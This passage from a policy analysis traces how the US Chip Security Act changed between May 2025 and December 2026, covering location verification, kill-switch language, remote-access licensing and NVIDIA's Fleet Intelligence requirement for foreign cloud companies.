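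A regulator can check attestation against other evidence, such as inspections or sales records, and correct a mistake when the two disagree. But finding out later that a remote shutdown was a mistake doesn't bring the data center back online, so safeguards have to work before the command takes effect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

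That precaution could fail if chips stopped automatically whenever they failed attestation. An attacker could then stop them without the disable key, by revoking a valid certificate or withdrawing a correct reference value. In NVIDIA's system, one company controls both the certificates and the reference values.

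## What have lawmakers and chipmakers chosen so far?

By early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring checks to confirm that exported AI chips had not been diverted to China. NVIDIA had announced a similar check for some of its customers. Neither had adopted a remote off switch, although one of the lawmakers involved had proposed something very similar.

In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters about plans for a bill with two parts. One would track exported chips. The other, in effect an operating licence, would keep a chip from starting up unless it was properly licensed under the export rules. Foster became a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which members of both chambers introduced that month, but the Act would have required only the tracking.

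### The bill of May 2025

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* is dated May 8, 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name. It would have given the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip sold abroad.

The bill would have required companies with export licences to tell Commerce if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, was held by someone other than the approved user, or had been tampered with. It didn't provide for a constant stream of data to the government, but Commerce could also have kept a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and made licence holders supply the information. Such a record would have helped Commerce trace smuggled chips, but would also have shown how many exported chips each foreign customer had and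 where they were moved.

The more far-reaching part of the bill would have required Commerce, within a year, to study several later mechanisms, including "workload verification methods" and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Workload verification would mean proving how a chip had been used. Modifying a chip could mean anything from slowing it down to shutting it off.

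Commerce would have had to require any of these mechanisms it judged appropriate within two more years. The bill would thus have let Commerce introduce a kill switch without another vote in Congress, though it didn't mandate one. A mechanism could serve any national security or foreign policy objective that Commerce thought appropriate, so a government worried about American leverage over its data centers would have had good reason to object.

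### From location to diversion

Later versions required less of the chips and gave the Commerce Department more choice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) already let companies use on-site audits or certifications instead of timed replies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill.

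As Rehman notes, the committee's version extended the first deadline from 180 days to a year. It also changed what companies had to verify, from a chip's location to whether anyone had illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". Rehman suspects that pressure from the chip industry explains the longer deadlines.

In June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding a revised text to the annual defense bill. The table compares that text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), with the original House bill.

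| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must verify | The chip's location | That nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| First deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Accepted methods | Any feasible form of location verification | Audits, company declarations, timed replies or other methods that Commerce accepts |
| Reports to Commerce | Required when a licence holder has credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce may require them when a check can't rule out diversion |
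| Record of locations and users | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |
| Workload verification | Commerce must study it | Not mentioned |
| Changing how smuggled chips work | Commerce must study it | Not mentioned |
| Kill switch | Not mentioned | Commerce is under no instruction to require one |
| Later mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional even then |

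Companies may have to disclose less now that the test is diversion rather than location. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. A chip moved from Malaysia to Indonesia without permission could therefore pass the June test, though the original bill would have required a report. The June test would still cover the 2,400 smuggled chips in the CNAS case.

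The reporting rule in the June version of the bill could cover more cases than the one in the May 2025 version, if Commerce chose to adopt it. Under the May version, a company could have argued that an unanswered location check wasn't credible information. The June rule would apply whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it was allowed to be, including when the check went unanswered. Companies would first get a reasonable time to repair the mechanism or check again.

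#### Two meanings of "attestation"

One of the accepted methods in the June text is a periodic "attestation", which here means a company's statement that it can account for all its chips, not the signed report that a chip produces about its own firmware. The July 2025 draft used the clearer word "certifications".

A company headquartered in the United States, or another company that Commerce considered reliable, could make this statement about its own data centers abroad. An American company would have to show Commerce that it continuously controlled the chips, including their repair and disposal. Amazon or Microsoft could probably comply this way without any new feature on the chip. That would be cheap and keep data about individual chips inside the company, but the government would rely mainly on the company's word and its controls.

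Rehman objects that inspections are only one option on the list, and that Commerce decides which method to require. Under the June text, Commerce could indeed set different requirements for different regions and companies. For instance, it could accept declarations from a large American cloud provider in Japan and require timed replies from an unfamiliar reseller in Malaysia. This is a sensible way to concentrate checks where the risk is greatest, but the law's effect on privacy would depend heavily on the rules Commerce wrote afterward.

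### Does the Act forbid kill switches?

Under the June text of the Act, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary [of Commerce] to" require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That clause doesn't forbid kill switches, although CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes it and describes the Act as forbidding them.

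Under this clause, the Secretary does not have to require a kill switch, but the clause does not forbid requiring one. If Congress had wanted to forbid this, it could have written that the Secretary *may not* require a kill switch.

Whether Commerce could require a stop command anyway depends on the rest of the section. The first set of requirements would make that hard to justify, because a mechanism must help to verify that nobody has diverted the chip, and a stop command doesn't do that. A geofence is less clear-cut because it combines a location check with a shutdown.

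The provisions on later mechanisms are looser. Commerce would have to study ways to prevent tampering, along with "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. An expiring licence is one such method. Commerce could then require any "enhanced" mechanism it found appropriate. A chip company that challenged a licensing rule in court would cite the kill-switch clause as evidence that Congress did not intend to allow such a rule. That argument might well succeed, but a ban would make it unnecessary.

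The June text also leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law in place, and it would not stop NVIDIA from adding a switch on its own initiative. The text neither requires nor forbids kill switches. The lack of a ban may not matter much to an American cloud company, because the rules would not apply to chips inside the United States. A foreign government planning a ten-year investment in American chips has more reason to care, because the decision on kill switches would rest with whoever ran the Commerce Department during those years.

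Under a neighboring clause, Commerce likewise does not have to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The first checks would therefore probably run in software or firmware on existing designs, which would make them quicker to introduce but easier for an owner with physical access to defeat.

### Objections and replies

Supporters of the Act argue mainly that Commerce can't find smuggled chips with its present methods. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can't keep up with smuggling on the scale described in a *Financial Times* report, which found that more than $1 billion worth of controlled NVIDIA chips was smuggled into China in three months of 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be over 33,000 chips, about 14 times as many as in the Malaysian case.

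#### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in March 2026 that chip tracking was "potentially infeasible", whereas Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that tracking mandates were feasible. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), the company never put anything in writing and did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked it to confirm Foster's description.

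Both statements could be true, if NVIDIA's engineers meant the basic exchange of messages and the association meant reliable use on millions of chips.

The June text partly answers the objection. Commerce could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law took effect, and it would first have to assess their cost. If timed replies turned out to be impractical, companies could use audits or declarations. At least one of these options is probably feasible, since companies already count their equipment. However, a better technique invented the following year would have to wait for the later round of mechanisms.

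Commerce could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily. It would have to show that foreign chips outside the rules were available in sufficient volume and that its other powers couldn't deal with the problem. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis.

#### Is it safe?

The cybersecurity objection is that a compulsory mechanism puts the same extra code on a very large number of chips, so one flaw could affect all of them. The objection applies to both location checks and kill switches.

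Supporters can reply that the June text doesn't direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. Commerce would also have to consult security and privacy experts before writing its rules. These safeguards are useful, but the strongest ones, the explicit duties to analyze new vulnerabilities and to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, apply only to the enhanced mechanisms that Commerce would consider up to two years later. It would make more sense to apply these duties to the first mechanisms too, because those would reach customers first.

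The record of chip locations creates a separate risk, because a hacker who copied it could learn where many of the largest foreign AI clusters are and who uses them. Commerce could reduce the damage by recording only each chip's country and approved user, which would be enough to detect most diversions to China.

Both versions of the bill also require an estimate of what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale. Cost is a better test than whether a mechanism can be broken at all. A $500 bypass would hardly matter to a smuggler selling a $30,000 chip, but one that cost $20,000 and sometimes ruined the chip would make many sales unprofitable.

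### The December defense bill

In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of changes to the Senate's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. The NDAA sets US defense policy each year, and Congress almost always passes it, so members try to attach measures that might not pass alone.

Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version of the defense bill that month over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. But the chip measures kept gaining support. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

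Five days later, House Armed Services chairman Mike Rogers released the negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The House could vote as soon as that week. As of December 9, the bill still needed approval from the House and Senate and the president's signature.

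Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report, describes the requirement as a compulsory security mechanism on exported data-center AI chips to verify whether they have been diverted. This is closer to the June approach than to the original demand for each chip's location. Neither report mentions the kill-switch clause, workload monitoring or who would receive the data, so claims about those points based on earlier versions need checking against the final wording.

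If the June deadlines remained unchanged and the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its plans by late July 2027 and propose rules by late September. Chips exported from the end of 2027 would need a mechanism. Commerce would have until the end of 2028 to assess enhanced mechanisms and could wait until the end of 2030 to require them. Rehman thinks such timescales are too long given how fast AI is developing, and points out that Commerce is free to act sooner.

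#### Customers who rent chips remotely

The defense bill would regulate access by remote customers, whom location checks can't detect. It would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited by Shepardson and Freifeld. Busan Ilbo reports that the rule would apply when companies from China and other countries of concern use advanced chips abroad above a certain scale.

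This is an ordinary legal duty and needs no feature on the chip. It works only if cloud companies know who their customers are. A threshold would spare small users, but it would also give large ones a reason to split their orders. If the threshold were 1,000 chips, a company could rent 900 from each of four providers and have 3,600 without a licence, unless the providers or Commerce compared their records. Those records could be more sensitive than a chip's location, since they would show who was renting computing power and how much.

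The June version of the Chip Security Act would require Commerce, in its first assessment, to look for ways to verify whether anyone had illegally diverted or accessed a chip. But the requirement that follows covers only diversion.

### NVIDIA's own requirement

NVIDIA acted before lawmakers did, previewing Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as software that customers could choose whether to install. According to Newsroom America, NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

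On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, often called neoclouds. Voltgrid News reported that the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a substantial trial, but even if each GPU were as powerful as several H100s, together they would provide no more than a few percent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates chip companies had sold by the end of 2025.

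NVIDIA did not say when the requirement would start or which chip models it would cover. If it covered Hopper GPUs, for which the service has no integrity check, their owners would have to send telemetry but could not use the service to prove that their firmware was genuine.

NVIDIA also didn't explain what would happen to a company that refused. Fleet Intelligence can't stop a GPU, so chips the company already owned would presumably keep running. NVIDIA's obvious means of pressure is to withhold future chips or support. Losing future supply could be almost as serious as losing some of its present fleet for a cloud company that needs each new generation to stay competitive. But the company would have time to finish its customers' jobs and look for another supplier.

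The announcement also left open whether NVIDIA would share the results with regulators, and NVIDIA might not get to decide. Under the May 2025 bill, Commerce could have demanded information for its record of chip locations and users only from companies with export licences. The June amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding exported chips, which clearly includes NVIDIA. Commerce could ask for what it needed to maintain that record, but it would be much harder to justify demanding utilization or power readings for it.

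NVIDIA's focus on foreign neoclouds fits the June bill well. Large American cloud companies could rely on their own declarations, while smaller foreign ones could use timed replies to a "trusted landmark server". The bill doesn't specify who should run that server, and NVIDIA already has one. But a neocloud that ran Fleet Intelligence on its default settings would also send minute-by-minute telemetry, so NVIDIA's commercial requirement could be more intrusive in that respect than anything in the bill.

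### How China and other importers are affected

In July 2026, well before the negotiated bill appeared, China denounced the US proposal to add the three chip measures to the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The complaint covered export restrictions as well as tracking, so it doesn't show Beijing's view of location checks alone. Beijing had already raised the issue of tracking specifically in the 2025 dispute over the H20.

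The defense bill would reduce the number of advanced American chips in China that anyone could lawfully track. McGuire said it would ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Busan Ilbo adds that the bill would cap shipments of each less powerful controlled chip to China and Macau at half the amount American customers received. The verification requirement, as worded in June, applies to covered chips exported to any foreign country, so it would include those sold lawfully to China. A Chinese buyer with a valid licence might then have to accept the kind of mechanism that China's regulator had objected to.

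Most of the burden would probably fall on countries that the rules are not aimed at. Busan Ilbo notes that the rules could apply to the NVIDIA chips that South Korean companies import. Some of these countries restrict what data companies may send abroad. The June text would require Commerce to explain how its rules would work there and to be flexible where local law required it. A timed reply should be easier to reconcile with such laws than a full telemetry feed. As an incentive, both versions of the bill would also let Commerce recommend looser export controls for countries that accept chips with these mechanisms.
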